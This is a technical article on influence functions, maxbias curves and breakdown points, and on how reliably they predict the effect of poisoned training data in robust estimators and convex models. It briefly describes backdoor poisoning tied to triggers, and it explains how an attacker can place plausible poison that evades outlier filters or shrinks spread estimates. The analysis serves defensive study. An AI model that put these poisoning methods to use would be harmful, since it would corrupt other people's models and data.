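# Influence functions and data poisoning: how reliable first-order approximations are under large contamination and in non-smooth models

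## Data contamination, M-estimators and the influence function

An influence function is the derivative of an estimate with respect to a small amount of added data. The idea comes from robust statistics, which looks for estimates that stay sensible when part of the data is wrong. Since 2017, machine-learning researchers have also used it to trace a trained model's behaviour back to particular training examples. That makes it an obvious tool for studying data poisoning, in which an adversary adds or alters training examples to change the resulting model.

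Suppose a company trains a spam filter on a million messages and later learns that an attacker wrote 3% of them. The company could measure how far those 30,000 messages moved the filter by retraining without them, if it knew which messages they were and could afford the run. The influence function gives an estimate without retraining, but it is the slope at zero contamination, and the filter was trained at 3%. Whether that slope is a good enough guide to the actual change depends a good deal on the kind of model and on how the estimate will be used.

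### Contaminated data

Robust statisticians describe bad data as a mixture. If F is the clean distribution and H is any other distribution, the observations follow

F_ε = (1 − ε)F + εH.

In the gross-error model, the contamination fraction ε is the share of the data that is wrong or that an attacker chose. Nagy (2025), in *Robust Statistical Methods*, describes the sampling as a coin toss in which each observation comes from H with probability ε and from F otherwise. H can be any distribution, such as a broad spread of measurement errors, one absurd value repeated many times, or a set of images that an attacker designed pixel by pixel.

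Contamination can be hard to see. Nagy mixes a standard normal distribution F with a normal distribution H that has the same centre and three times the spread. At ε = 0.15, the density of the mixture looks much like that of F. Yet from about ε = 0.1, the median estimates the centre more precisely than the average, which is the best available estimator when the data are purely normal.

In a finite data set, ε depends on how the bad points get in. Adding m bad points to n good ones gives ε = m/(n + m). Replacing m of the n points gives ε = m/n and also destroys m good points. An attacker who can choose which points to overwrite is somewhat stronger than the gross-error model allows, because in that model the clean part remains a fair sample from F. Removing data involves no H, and is usually done afterwards by an analyst trying to undo the damage, working from the contaminated fit back towards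 the clean one.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, attribute anomalous training examples to natural causes such as measurement error, to labelling mistakes and to adversaries. An accidental anomaly may not be an error. Nagy gives the example of a cluster of 47 stars in Cygnus, four of which are giants with unusual combinations of temperature and brightness. The measurements are correct, but the four giants pull the average and the ellipse that summarises the spread well away from the other 43 stars.

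*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the adversary's goal. Untargeted poisoning aims to make the model worse on everything. Targeted poisoning aims to cause one behaviour, such as the misclassification of a particular input, and a backdoor attack ties that behaviour to a trigger pattern that the attacker can insert later. Measuring how far an attack moves the model therefore requires choosing a quantity that fits the goal. Average test error is the natural choice for untargeted poisoning, but it may barely change under a backdoor attack that works perfectly, so the measure there should be the loss on inputs that carry the trigger. One can take the derivative of either quantity.

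### M-estimators

An M-estimator is an estimate that minimises a sum of losses. For the centre t of a set of numbers x₁, …, xₙ, it minimises Σρ(xᵢ − t) for some loss function ρ. Where ρ has a derivative ψ = ρ′, called the score function, the estimate solves

Σψ(xᵢ − t) = 0.

The loss ρ(r) = r²/2 has the score ψ(r) = r and yields the mean. The loss ρ(r) = |r| yields the median. Its score is the sign of r, which is +1 for points above the estimate and −1 for points below, however far away they are.

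That difference in the scores has large effects. Rousseeuw (2019), in *Robust Statistics*, gives the example of the logarithms of ten people's annual incomes. Nine of them lie between 9.52 and 10.47. The tenth is 15.21, which corresponds to about four million dollars, while the others earn roughly twenty thousand. Including the tenth person raises the mean from 9.97 to 10.49, above all nine of the other values, but raises the median only from 9.96 to 9.98.

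Logistic regression, which sorts inputs into two classes, is an M-estimator with a vector of parameters θ in place of a single centre. With an input vector x and a label y equal to 1 or −1, the loss on one example is log(1 + exp(−yθᵀx)). Its gradient in θ is −σ(−yθᵀx)·y·x, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The factor σ(−yθᵀx) is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. It is near zero for an example that the model fits well and near one for an example that the model confidently gets wrong, so a flipped label typically produces a large gradient. The gradient also contains the factor x, so a badly fitted example with very large input values can affect the estimate much more than one with moderate values. Statisticians call this effect of a point's position in input space leverage.

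Much of modern machine learning has the same form. Neural networks are also trained to minimise a sum of losses over examples, though training may not reach a minimum and the loss surface is far from convex.

### The derivative at zero contamination

To differentiate with respect to data, treat the estimate as a function T of the whole distribution. T(F) is the value one would get from unlimited clean data. Now let H put all its mass on a single point x, and write δₓ for that distribution. The influence function is

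IF(x) = lim [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε, as ε falls to 0.

For the mean, T(F_ε) = (1 − ε)T(F) + εx, so IF(x) = x − T(F). In Rousseeuw's data, the tenth income lies 5.24 above the mean of the other nine and has a weight of one tenth, so the formula predicts a shift of 0.52, which matches the actual shift. The match is exact because the mean, unlike most estimators, is a linear function of ε.

For a general M-estimator of a centre, let t(ε) be the estimate under contamination at x. It solves

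(1 − ε)·E[ψ(X − t(ε))] + ε·ψ(x − t(ε)) = 0,

where E is the average over clean data X. Differentiate in ε and set ε = 0. This gives

−E[ψ(X − t₀)] + ψ(x − t₀) − t′(0)·E[ψ′(X − t₀)] = 0,

with t₀ the clean estimate. The leading term is zero, since t₀ solves the clean equation. Measuring x from t₀, what remains is

IF(x) = ψ(x) / E[ψ′(X)].

An M-estimator's influence function is proportional to its score function. It is unbounded in x for the mean and constant on either side of the centre for the median.

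The median needs an extra step because its score, sign(X − t), jumps at zero and has no useful derivative there. Nagy averages the score before differentiating. The average over a continuous distribution is smooth in t, and the calculation gives an influence of ±1/(2f(t₀)), where f is the clean density. This is about ±1.25 for a standard normal distribution.

With many parameters the argument runs the same way. Let θ₀ minimise the average clean loss E[ℓ(Z, θ)], where Z is a clean example, and mix in a point z with weight ε. The new minimiser θ(ε) satisfies

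(1 − ε)·E[∇ℓ(Z, θ(ε))] + ε·∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating at ε = 0 removes the clean gradient again and leaves H·θ′(0) + ∇ℓ(z, θ₀) = 0. Here, and in the formulas that follow, H stands for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and not for the contaminating distribution. Hence

IF(z) = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ₀).

The one-dimensional formula lacked the minus sign because ψ there was the derivative of the loss with respect to the residual x − t, and differentiating with respect to t instead flips the sign.

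Each step of this derivation used an assumption:

- **A minimum where the gradient vanishes.** Without it, the clean gradient does not drop out. A training run that stopped early leaves something behind.
- **An invertible Hessian.** Solving for θ′(0) means dividing by the curvature. If the loss is flat in some direction, the equation has no unique solution. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, assume a strictly convex loss and a positive definite Hessian, so that there is one minimum and the loss curves upward in every direction around it.
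- **Smoothness.** The average loss needs second derivatives in θ, and the minimiser must slide as ε grows. It must not jump.
- **Small ε.** The formula is exact only in the limit. Using it at 3% means ignoring every term in ε² and beyond, including the fact that the contaminated data have a different Hessian from the clean data. A Newton step, which uses the Hessian of the altered data, corrects for part of this.

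When contamination is spread over many points, the first-order shift is ε times the average of IF over the contaminating distribution. The points' contributions add, so the formula does not account for poisoned examples that reinforce each other.

Adding, replacing and removing data all reduce to changes of weight. In Koh and Liang's version, a new point gets extra weight ε while the weights of the others stay the same. The derivative is the same as when the old data are scaled by 1 − ε, because rescaling them does not move the minimum of their loss. Removing a point z from a sample of n changes its weight by −1/n and the parameters by about −IF(z)/n. Replacing z with z* moves a weight of 1/n from z to z*, which changes the parameters by about (IF(z*) − IF(z))/n. The two points need not be close together, so the formula covers a flipped label or a swapped word as well as a slightly altered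 pixel.

### From Hampel to machine learning

Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, presented the derivative as a way to study local robustness, that is, how an estimator behaves near an assumed model. Jaeckel (1972) had already derived nearly the same quantity in a Bell Laboratories memorandum, *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, in order to estimate variances and correct bias. The ordinary jackknife leaves out one observation at a time and uses the scatter of the resulting estimates to judge the precision of the full estimate. Jaeckel reduced an observation's weight slightly instead of setting it to zero, then let the reduction shrink to zero to obtain the derivative of the estimate with respect to that weight. For estimates that solve a score equation, the result is the formula above, with averages over the sample in place of averages over F. Giordano, Stephenson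 and colleagues (2019), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, used the idea to approximate the repeated refits that cross-validation and the bootstrap require, with less computation.

Koh and Liang brought the influence function into machine learning, where the obstacle was cost. Building and inverting the Hessian of a model with p parameters and n training examples takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, which is hopeless when p runs to millions. They avoided forming the matrix. Software can multiply a Hessian by a vector about as cheaply as it computes a gradient, and repeated products of this kind approximate H⁻¹ times the gradient of the loss at a chosen test example. A dot product with each training example's gradient then gives

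−∇ℓ(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z),

the rate at which the test loss changes as the weight on training example z goes up. A score of this sort is an influence estimate. The retraining effect is the change one would see by actually training again on the altered data.

The Hessian affects which training examples are scored as helpful or harmful. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and computed influence scores for a test image of a 7. Without the Hessian, every training 7 appeared to help and every 1 appeared to hurt. With the Hessian included, many of the training images scored as harmful were 7s. The inverse Hessian gives more influence to an example that pushes the parameters in a direction where the other examples vary little, because the rest of the data constrains the parameters less in that direction.

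### Ranking, predicting and bounding

People use influence scores for three purposes, which require different levels of accuracy. The least demanding is ranking, where someone cleaning a data set wants the most suspicious examples at the top of a list for a person to inspect. Koh and Liang proposed using influence scores to find errors in data sets this way. The order of the list would not change if every score were ten times too small.

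Predicting the size of an effect is harder, because the value itself has to be accurate. Koh and Liang removed single images from a set of 55,000 handwritten digits, retrained the model, and compared the actual change in test loss with the predicted change. For logistic regression the two matched closely, but each removal took away only 1/55,000 of the data. Poisoning 1% of the same data would involve 550 images at once, and the predicted effect would be the sum of the 550 individual predictions.

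A bound on the effect of contamination has to hold for every contaminating distribution. Hampel's gross-error sensitivity γ* is the largest absolute value of the influence function over all x, and to first order, contamination of fraction ε can shift the estimate by at most εγ*. For the median of standard normal data γ* is about 1.25, so 2% contamination should shift the estimate by no more than about 0.025 standard deviations. For the mean γ* is infinite, so there is no bound at any ε above zero. Nagy presents εγ* as an approximation that needs extra conditions. The maxbias curve gives the exact worst-case shift at each ε, and the breakdown point is the contamination fraction at which that shift becomes unbounded.

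## How far the influence function reaches: the maxbias curve and the breakdown point

The bound εγ* is linear in ε, and its slope, the gross-error sensitivity, depends only on how the estimator behaves at zero contamination. The exact worst case, given by the maxbias curve, is close to this line for small ε but departs from it as ε grows. For a few simple estimators, one can calculate the curve and see for which values of ε the line is a good approximation.

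### The worst case as a curve

Write B(ε) for the largest shift that contamination of fraction ε can cause:

B(ε) = sup |T((1 − ε)F + εH) − T(F)|, over all distributions H.

This function of ε is the maxbias curve. "Bias" here means error that collecting more data doesn't remove. T is the value the estimator converges to as the sample grows, so making the sample ten times larger, with 3% still poisoned, reduces the noise but not the shift.

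The breakdown point ε* is the smallest ε at which B(ε) is infinite. For a finite sample of n values, Rousseeuw defines it as m/n, where m is the smallest number of values an adversary must replace to be able to move the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean, m is 1, so the breakdown point is 1/n, which falls to zero as the sample grows. For the median of an odd number of values, m is (n + 1)/2, so the breakdown point is just over half. No estimator that shifts and stretches along with the data can do better than about half, because once the bad points outnumber the good ones, there is no way to tell from the data which group is good.

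The maxbias curve contains the other two measures. Berrendero and Zamar (1995), in *On the Maxbias Curve of Residual Admissible Robust Regression Estimates*, point out that under regularity conditions its slope at zero is γ*, and that ε* is the place where it goes to infinity. Rousseeuw draws all three in one graph, with ε on the horizontal axis and the worst shift on the vertical. The curve leaves the origin along a straight line of slope γ*, bends upward away from it, and climbs towards a vertical asymptote at ε*. He compares this with a mechanical observation of Galileo's from 1638: the effect of a small weight is proportional to the weight, while the effect of a large one is not, and ends in breakage. (Some estimators have a maxbias curve with no finite slope at zero, and for them there is no line to draw.)

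The median of a standard normal distribution is simple enough to work out by hand. To push it upward as far as possible, an adversary places all the contamination above the point where the median will end up. Half of the total mass must then lie below the new median t, and all of that half is clean, so (1 − ε)Φ(t) = 1/2, where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. Hence

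B(ε) = Φ⁻¹(1/(2 − 2ε)).

The curve's slope at zero is √(π/2), about 1.253, the median's gross-error sensitivity. As ε approaches one half, the argument of Φ⁻¹ approaches 1, so the curve goes to infinity.

Poison can reach this worst case without extreme values. At ε = 0.25 the median moves to 0.431, and poison placed anywhere above 0.431 produces the full shift. A third of the clean data also lies above that point, so a filter that looks for outliers would not detect poison placed just above it.

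### Testing the line on the median

In *Robust Statistics: The Approach Based on Influence Functions*, Hampel, Ronchetti and colleagues (1986) give the rule of thumb that linear extrapolation from zero contamination is quite accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point and usable up to about half of it. They present this as an empirical finding about M-estimators in simple location models, not as a theorem.

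For the median, with ε* = 0.5, the rule gives the two limits as ε = 0.125 and ε = 0.25. The table compares the line with the exact curve, and its third column gives a variant of the line.

| Contamination fraction ε | Line: 1.253 × ε | Variant: 1.253 × ε/(1 − ε) | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| 0.125 | 0.157 | 0.179 | 0.180 |
| 0.25 | 0.313 | 0.418 | 0.431 |
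| 0.40 | 0.501 | 0.836 | 0.967 |
| 0.49 | 0.614 | 1.204 | 2.062 |

The line εγ* falls 13% short of the true worst case at a quarter of the breakdown point, and 27% short at half of it. At ε = 0.40 it gives about half the true figure. So "quite accurate" means an error of about an eighth here, and "usable" an error of more than a quarter. That is good enough for comparing two estimators or for a rough sense of scale. It does not guarantee an upper bound, because the line is below the curve at every ε above zero. A defender who quotes εγ* as the most that an attacker could achieve understates the risk, though only slightly at 2% contamination.

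The reason for the shortfall comes out of the equation that defines an M-estimator. Take a bounded, non-decreasing score ψ that is symmetric about zero, let b be its largest value, and put the contamination far above the data, where its score is b. The estimate t solves (1 − ε)·E[ψ(X − t)] + εb = 0, with E the average over clean data. Differentiating in ε, and using the equation itself to eliminate E[ψ(X − t)], gives the slope of the maxbias curve at any ε:

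B′(ε) = b / ((1 − ε)² · E[ψ′(X − t)]).

The slope of the maxbias curve at ε = 0 is b/E[ψ′(X)], the gross-error sensitivity. The slope increases with ε for two reasons. Clean data make up a smaller part of the mixture, which divides the slope by (1 − ε)². The estimate also moves to where there are fewer clean points, which lowers E[ψ′(X − t)] in the denominator. (For the median, whose score has a jump, this average is twice the clean density at t.) The median's curve is 1.95 times as steep at ε = 0.25 as at zero, and 4.4 times as steep at ε = 0.40. Extrapolating with the influence function uses the slope at ε = 0 throughout.

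The same equation also gives the breakdown point. Because E[ψ(X − t)] cannot fall below −b, a solution exists only while εb < (1 − ε)b, that is, while ε < 1/2. This holds for any bounded, symmetric ψ, whatever its width or shape.

The table's third column gives ε/(1 − ε), the number of bad points per good point. This unit suits Koh and Liang's version of the derivative, which adds weight for new points and leaves the old weights unchanged. The slope at zero is the same in both units, but a straight line in one is a curve in the other, so the extrapolations differ. At ε = 0.25, which is one bad point for every three good ones, extrapolating in ε gives 0.313 and extrapolating in ε/(1 − ε) gives 0.418. The second is much closer for the median because it allows for the clean data's shrinking share of the sample. For the mean it would be worse, overstating the shift by a third, because the mean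 is exactly linear in ε. An influence function fixes only the slope at zero, so the extrapolation also depends on the choice of unit, which people often make without noticing.

All these figures are for the worst poison. With milder poison the line can overestimate the shift instead. Suppose every bad value equals 0.1, slightly above the clean centre. The influence function of the median is the same for all values above the centre, so the line again predicts a shift of 0.501 at ε = 0.40. The actual median reaches 0.1 at ε = 0.074 and stays there as ε grows, because poison at 0.1 cannot pull it any further. The prediction at ε = 0.40 is therefore five times too large.

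### The mean: an exact line and an infinite worst case

The mean is linear in the contamination fraction ε, so for poison at a fixed value, extrapolating from the influence function gives the exact estimate at 1%, 30% or 90% contamination.

Yet the mean has a breakdown point of zero. For any ε > 0, an adversary can shift it by M by placing the poison M/ε above the clean mean. At ε = 0.001, that distance is 1,000M. Such values may look absurd in the data, but nothing in the estimator excludes them. The rule of thumb therefore gives no usable range for the mean, because a quarter of its breakdown point is also zero.

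For the mean, the linear approximation gives the exact effect of poisoned points the analyst already has, but an analyst who hasn't seen the points can't guarantee any limit on their effect. Hampel and colleagues' rule concerns guarantees made in advance, so it uses the worst slope over all x. Influence scores for known points can therefore be accurate even when the estimator has a low breakdown point and is unsafe.

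One bad value can also defeat the usual check for outliers, which flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. In Rousseeuw's income data, the nine ordinary values have a standard deviation of 0.27, and adding the four-million-dollar income raises it to 1.68. That income then lies only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean, so the check misses it. The check could never flag anything in a sample of ten, because no value among ten can lie more than 9/√10, or 2.85, sample standard deviations from their mean. Statisticians call this failure masking, and it arises because the standard deviation, like the mean, breaks down with a single point. Measured from the median, in units of a spread estimate based on the middle half of the data, the same income lies 31 units out.

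Estimates of spread can also fail by collapsing towards zero. Rousseeuw therefore takes the breakdown point of a spread estimate to be the smaller of two contamination fractions, the one that can make it explode and the one that can make it implode. An attacker might prefer implosion, because clean points look like outliers when the estimated spread is tiny, and a defender who filters on it will throw them away.

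### One influence function, two breakdown points

Could one at least read the breakdown point off the influence function? A pair of standard estimators shows that one cannot.

The 25% trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the data and averages the middle half. The Huber estimator is the M-estimator whose score ψ(r) equals r for residuals between −b and b, −b for residuals below that range, and b for residuals above it. It treats moderate residuals as the mean does and large ones as the median does.

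For a clean distribution symmetric about zero, let q be the point with a share α of the data above it. The influence function of the α-trimmed mean is x/(1 − 2α) for x between −q and q, and ±q/(1 − 2α) beyond. A point in the tail gets trimmed, but adding it moves a clean point near the cutoff back into the average, so it has the same influence as a point at the cutoff. For the Huber estimator, the general formula ψ(x)/E[ψ′(X)] gives x/P(|X| ≤ b) for x between −b and b, and ±b/P(|X| ≤ b) beyond. The two functions are identical when b = q, since the share of data between −q and q is 1 − 2α.

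For α = 0.25 and a standard normal distribution, q is 0.6745. Rousseeuw's slides print b = 1.349 for this case, with an efficiency of 95%. Their formula divides q by 1 − 2α, which gives the gross-error sensitivity of both the trimmed mean and the Huber estimator, 0.6745/0.5 = 1.349, not the constant b. The efficiencies, which measure precision on clean normal data relative to the mean, confirm this. Croux and Haesbroeck, in *Maxbias Curves of Robust Location Estimators based on Subranges*, give 84% for the 25% trimmed mean. The Huber estimator has the same efficiency at b = 0.6745, but 95% at b = 1.349.

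So the two estimators have the same influence function, the same γ* and the same precision on clean data. Their breakdown points are 25% for the trimmed mean and 50% for the Huber estimator. Croux and Haesbroeck derive a formula for the trimmed mean's maxbias curve. For the Huber estimator with a known spread, one can solve the score equation above numerically. At the standard normal distribution the results are:

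| ε | Common line: 1.349 × ε | Trimmed mean, worst case | Huber estimator, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.090 |
| 0.125 | 0.169 | 0.200 | 0.194 |
| 0.25 | 0.337 | 0.545 | 0.463 |
| 0.40 | 0.540 | infinite | 1.04 |

Up to 12.5% contamination, the curves for the trimmed mean and the Huber estimator are hard to tell apart. At 25% the trimmed mean is somewhat worse, and above 25% an adversary can move it anywhere, while the Huber estimator is off by about one standard deviation at 40%. In practice one has to estimate the spread from the contaminated data, which inflates it and reduces the Huber estimator's advantage. Croux and Haesbroeck estimated the spread too and found the two curves very close up to 25%, with the Huber estimator slightly ahead.

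When the poison lies far above the clean data and makes up less than a quarter of the mixture, the upper trimming of the 25% trimmed mean removes all of it. The estimate is still biased, because the poison fills part of the upper quota, so the trimming removes more low clean values than high ones. At exactly 25% poison, the upper trimming removes only the poison, the lower trimming removes the bottom third of the clean data, and the estimate is the mean of the top two thirds of a standard normal distribution, which is 0.545. With slightly more poison, some of it survives the trimming and enters the average.

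The curve thus climbs to about 0.55 at ε = 0.25 and then jumps to infinity, with no vertical asymptote. Croux and Haesbroeck note that the trimmed mean's curve has an asymptote only if the clean distribution has no finite mean, contrary to the common belief that every maxbias curve rises towards one at its breakdown point. For normal data the worst shift is 0.37 at 20% contamination and 0.50 at 24%. The curve steepens between these levels, but an analyst who saw only these two values would hardly expect the trimmed mean to fail completely at 25%.

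The size of the jump depends on how extreme the poison can be. At 26% contamination, poison amounting to 1% of the mixture survives the trimming, and it has a weight of 2% because the average is over half the mixture. If this poison lies 10 standard deviations out, the estimate shifts by 0.74, and at 100 standard deviations it shifts by 2.5. The worst-case shift is infinite because the gross-error model puts no limit on the values. For data with a fixed range, such as pixel brightness, the trimmed mean deteriorates quickly beyond 25% contamination, but its error stays finite.

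The breakdown point does not determine the curve either. The midpoint between the 25th and 75th percentiles also breaks down at 25%, but Croux and Haesbroeck's formula gives it a worst shift of 0.52 at 20% contamination and 0.89 at 24%, well above the trimmed mean's figures. They also warn that the worst poison is not always infinitely far away. For the midpoint of the shortest interval that holds a fixed share of the data, very distant points do no harm, and the most damaging ones lie much closer to the clean centre.

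Estimators with the same influence function and the same breakdown point can still differ considerably in robustness. *Robust and efficient estimation of the residual scale in linear regression* (Van Aelst, Willems and Zamar, 2013) shows this for estimates of the size of the errors around a fitted line. It describes families of estimators that share an influence function, and many members of these families also share a breakdown point. Their robustness differs because they take their residuals from different regression fits. The choice of fit has no effect at zero contamination, so it doesn't change the influence function, but it does change the maxbias curve.

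At every ε, the median has the smallest maxbias of any location estimator that shifts and stretches along with the data, so it would be the best choice if only the worst case mattered. However, its efficiency on clean normal data is 64%. Among the simple estimators they compare, Croux and Haesbroeck favour the 25% trimmed mean, because its maxbias curve is nearly as low as the median's up to 25% contamination and it is considerably more precise. That advice is sound if one is confident that contamination stays below 25%.

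### Shifts that stop short of breakdown

An attacker seldom needs to push an estimate to infinity. If a spam filter blocks every message that scores above 0.5, and the attacker's message scores 0.53, lowering the score by 0.03 is enough. The breakdown point doesn't measure how much of the data the attacker must change to cause such a shift. An estimator with a breakdown point of 50% may shift by 0.03 when an attacker changes 1% of the data.

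In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) define the threshold breakdown point for a distance η as m/n, where m is the smallest number of the n data values that an adversary must replace to move the estimate by at least η from its value on the actual data. Letting η go to infinity recovers the ordinary breakdown point. They also define the m-sensitivity, which is the largest shift that replacing m values can cause. It amounts to a maxbias curve for one particular data set.

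For M-estimators of a centre with a non-decreasing score, they obtain exact formulas. The idea is that an adversary who wants to push the estimate θ up should take the m smallest values, which pull it down most, and move them to plus infinity. Number the data from smallest to largest as x₍₁₎, …, x₍ₙ₎. A rise of η is possible when

Σψ(x₍ᵢ₎ − θ − η) + m·ψ(∞) ≥ 0, with the sum over i > m.

The condition for pushing downward is the mirror image, and the adversary picks whichever direction is easier.

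Rousseeuw's nine ordinary incomes, in logarithms and sorted, are 9.52, 9.68, 9.91, 9.92, 9.96, 9.99, 10.08, 10.16 and 10.47. The median is 9.96. An adversary who wants to raise it by replacing two values can replace 9.52 and 9.68 with two huge incomes, which makes the median 10.08, a rise of 0.12. The formula gives the same result. At θ + η = 10.08, four of the seven remaining values lie below, one lies exactly there and two lie above, so their signs add up to −2. The two replacements contribute +2, so the total is zero and the condition just holds. It fails for any larger η. Two replacements can lower the median only to 9.91, so 0.12 is the furthest they can move it.

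The table gives the largest shift for each number of replaced values, and its third column gives the first-order prediction. If we treat the data as normal, replacing a value below the median with one above it changes that point's influence from −1.253σ to +1.253σ. With σ = 0.27, the standard deviation of the nine incomes, the predicted shift is 0.075 for each replacement. The last column gives the largest shift in the mean when the replacement values must stay between 9.52 and 10.47, the range of the real values.

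| Values replaced | Median, largest shift | Median, first-order prediction | Mean, values kept within the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 5 | no limit | 0.38 | 0.37 |

An attacker must replace three of the nine values to move the median by 0.25, so the threshold breakdown point for that distance is 3/9. For a shift of 0.5 it is 4/9. The ordinary breakdown point is 5/9, which does not reflect that four replacements can already move the median income from about $21,000 to about $35,000. The first-order prediction of the shift is too high for one or two replacements, because the values near the centre are closer together than they would be under a normal distribution. It is too low for three or four, and at five it is 0.38, although the shift is then unbounded.

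An attacker who can replace one value with a number of any size can move the mean as far as they like. But with up to four replacements, an attacker can shift the median as far as possible using only values within the ordinary range, and once three or more values are bad, an attacker confined to that range can move the median further than the mean. The median therefore protects against a few extreme values, but less against a large minority of plausible ones, which a careful attacker would supply.

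Replacing values also does more damage than adding them. In a large normal sample, replacing a fraction ε moves the median by up to Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε), which is 0.319 at ε = 0.125 and 0.674 at ε = 0.25. The gross-error model gave 0.180 and 0.431. Ke and Avella Medina work out the large-sample limit of the m-sensitivity for smooth bounded scores. Writing η for the upward shift, θ₀ for the clean estimate and q for the point below which a fraction ε of the clean data lies, the slope of their curve is

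η′(ε) = [ψ(∞) − ψ(q − θ₀ − η)] / ∫ψ′(x − θ₀ − η) dF(x), with the integral over x > q.

The numerator is the gap between the score of the inserted point and the score of the clean point it replaces. The denominator measures how strongly the remaining clean data resist a shift in the estimate. At ε = 0 the slope is 2γ*, because the replaced point had the maximum influence in the opposite direction. They identify their limit with the classical maxbias curve, which is correct for contamination by replacement. Under the gross-error model, the curve's initial slope is only γ*. Anyone comparing a measured poisoning effect with εγ* should therefore first check whether the attacker added or replaced data.

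The threshold breakdown point depends on the data, unlike the ordinary breakdown point, which is usually the same for every data set of a given size. Ke and Avella Medina simulated samples of 1,000 values from normal, uniform and Cauchy distributions (the Cauchy has tails so heavy that it has no mean) and applied an estimator of the centre that also estimates the spread. The same contamination tended to move the estimate further in the heavier-tailed samples. There is no exact formula when the spread is estimated too, because the adversary can attack the spread and the centre at once, so they compute upper and lower bounds. They also provide a bootstrap method, which randomly reweights the data, to put confidence intervals around the threshold breakdown point, since it varies from sample to sample.

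Their main example considers how much the data must change to alter the result of a test. In a trial of whether calcium lowers blood pressure, 10 African-American men took calcium and 11 took a placebo. A one-sided test using robust estimates of the two group centres does not find a significant effect. Changing a single man's value can make the effect significant at the 5% level, but not at the stricter 0.1% level, even after allowing for sampling variability. By the ordinary breakdown point, the procedure withstands contamination of up to half of the smaller group, or five men. This correctly describes when the estimates can become arbitrarily large, but it is a poor description of how fragile the test result was at the 5% level.

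The exact formulas apply to estimates of a single number, and Ke and Avella Medina name robust linear regression as a natural extension. The older maxbias theory for regression is also difficult. In 1995, Berrendero and Zamar wrote that statisticians knew the curves of only a few robust regression estimates, and only for inputs with an elliptical distribution, such as the normal. They calculated the curve of one robust regression estimate for several input distributions and found that heavy-tailed inputs raised it. For larger models, machine-learning researchers have approximated the data-set version of the curve by using influence functions to find the group of points with the most effect. This makes the calculation feasible, but it relies on extrapolating from zero contamination, which an exact curve would have let them check.

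## Adding or removing large groups of data in smooth convex models

An influence estimate for a group of points is the sum of the estimates for its members. The loss in a smooth, convex model has no kinks and no separate minima, so any error in the sum comes from extrapolating too far. In least squares and regularised logistic regression, which are both smooth and convex, most of this error can be traced to a single matrix.

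### The Hessian of the altered data

Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the sum of n training losses. An analyst wants to know what they would be without a group S of k training points. Write gᵢ for the gradient of the loss on point i at θ̂. Write H for the Hessian of the summed loss (n times the average Hessian in the earlier formulas) and H_S for the part of H that comes from the group. There are two standard approximations to the retrained parameters:

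Influence estimate: θ̂ + H⁻¹ Σgᵢ

Newton step: θ̂ + (H − H_S)⁻¹ Σgᵢ

Both sums run over the group. The n gradients add up to zero at θ̂, so the remaining loss has gradient −Σgᵢ there. The Newton step minimizes a quadratic approximation to the remaining loss, with this gradient and the remaining curvature H − H_S. The influence estimate uses the same gradient but the old curvature H, which still includes the removed points.

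For added points, the influence estimate is θ̂ − H⁻¹Σgᵢ and the Newton step gives θ̂ − (H + H_S)⁻¹Σgᵢ. The influence estimate omits H_S, the curvature of the new points' loss, which limits how far the parameters move.

The Newton step is exact for a squared loss because the loss is quadratic. With other smooth losses, the curvature changes as the parameters move, so some error remains. The Newton step also takes more computation, because it needs a new inverse for each group, while influence functions can reuse one inverse of H for every group. Its estimates aren't additive either, so an analyst can't score each point once and add up the scores for any group.

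### Many copies of one point

Least squares shows how large the difference can get. The loss on a point is half its squared residual, and the Hessian H is the sum of xxᵀ over the data. The leverage of a point is h = xᵀH⁻¹x. Suppose the group consists of m identical copies of one point. Then

(H − m·xxᵀ)H⁻¹x = (1 − mh)x,

and therefore (H − m·xxᵀ)⁻¹x = H⁻¹x/(1 − mh). The gradients of the copies all point along x, so removing the copies has exactly 1/(1 − mh) times the effect that the influence estimate predicts. Adding m copies has 1/(1 + mh) times the predicted effect, by the same argument with a plus sign. In each case h is the leverage in the data that the analyst starts from.

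| Copies m, each with h = 0.02 | Removal: actual ÷ predicted | Addition: actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 5.0 | 0.56 |
| 49 | 50 | 0.51 |

For one point with leverage h = 0.02, the influence estimate is accurate to about 2%. For m = 40 copies of that point, it understates the effect of removing them fivefold and overstates the effect of adding them 1.8-fold. A leverage of 0.02 is the average in a regression with 20 parameters and 1,000 points, because leverages sum to the number of parameters. In that regression, 40 copies are 4% of the data. The copies supply a share mh of the curvature in the direction in which they move the fit, so removing all 40 takes away 80% of that curvature.

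Adding higher-order terms improves the influence estimate only slowly. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, show that for least squares the Taylor series in the weight of the removed group is a geometric series in a matrix of leverages. If the group is m copies of a point with leverage h, the series is 1 + mh + (mh)² + …, and the influence estimate keeps only the first term. At mh = 0.8 the second-order estimate is 1.8, while the true value is 5, and getting within 10% takes eleven terms.

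Suppose an attacker adds 40 copies of a point whose leverage in the clean data is 0.02. An influence estimate computed from the clean fit overstates the resulting shift by a factor of 1.8. In the poisoned fit, each copy has a leverage of only 0.011, and an influence estimate computed from that fit understates the effect of removing all 40 copies by the same factor. The two estimates of the same change therefore differ more than threefold.

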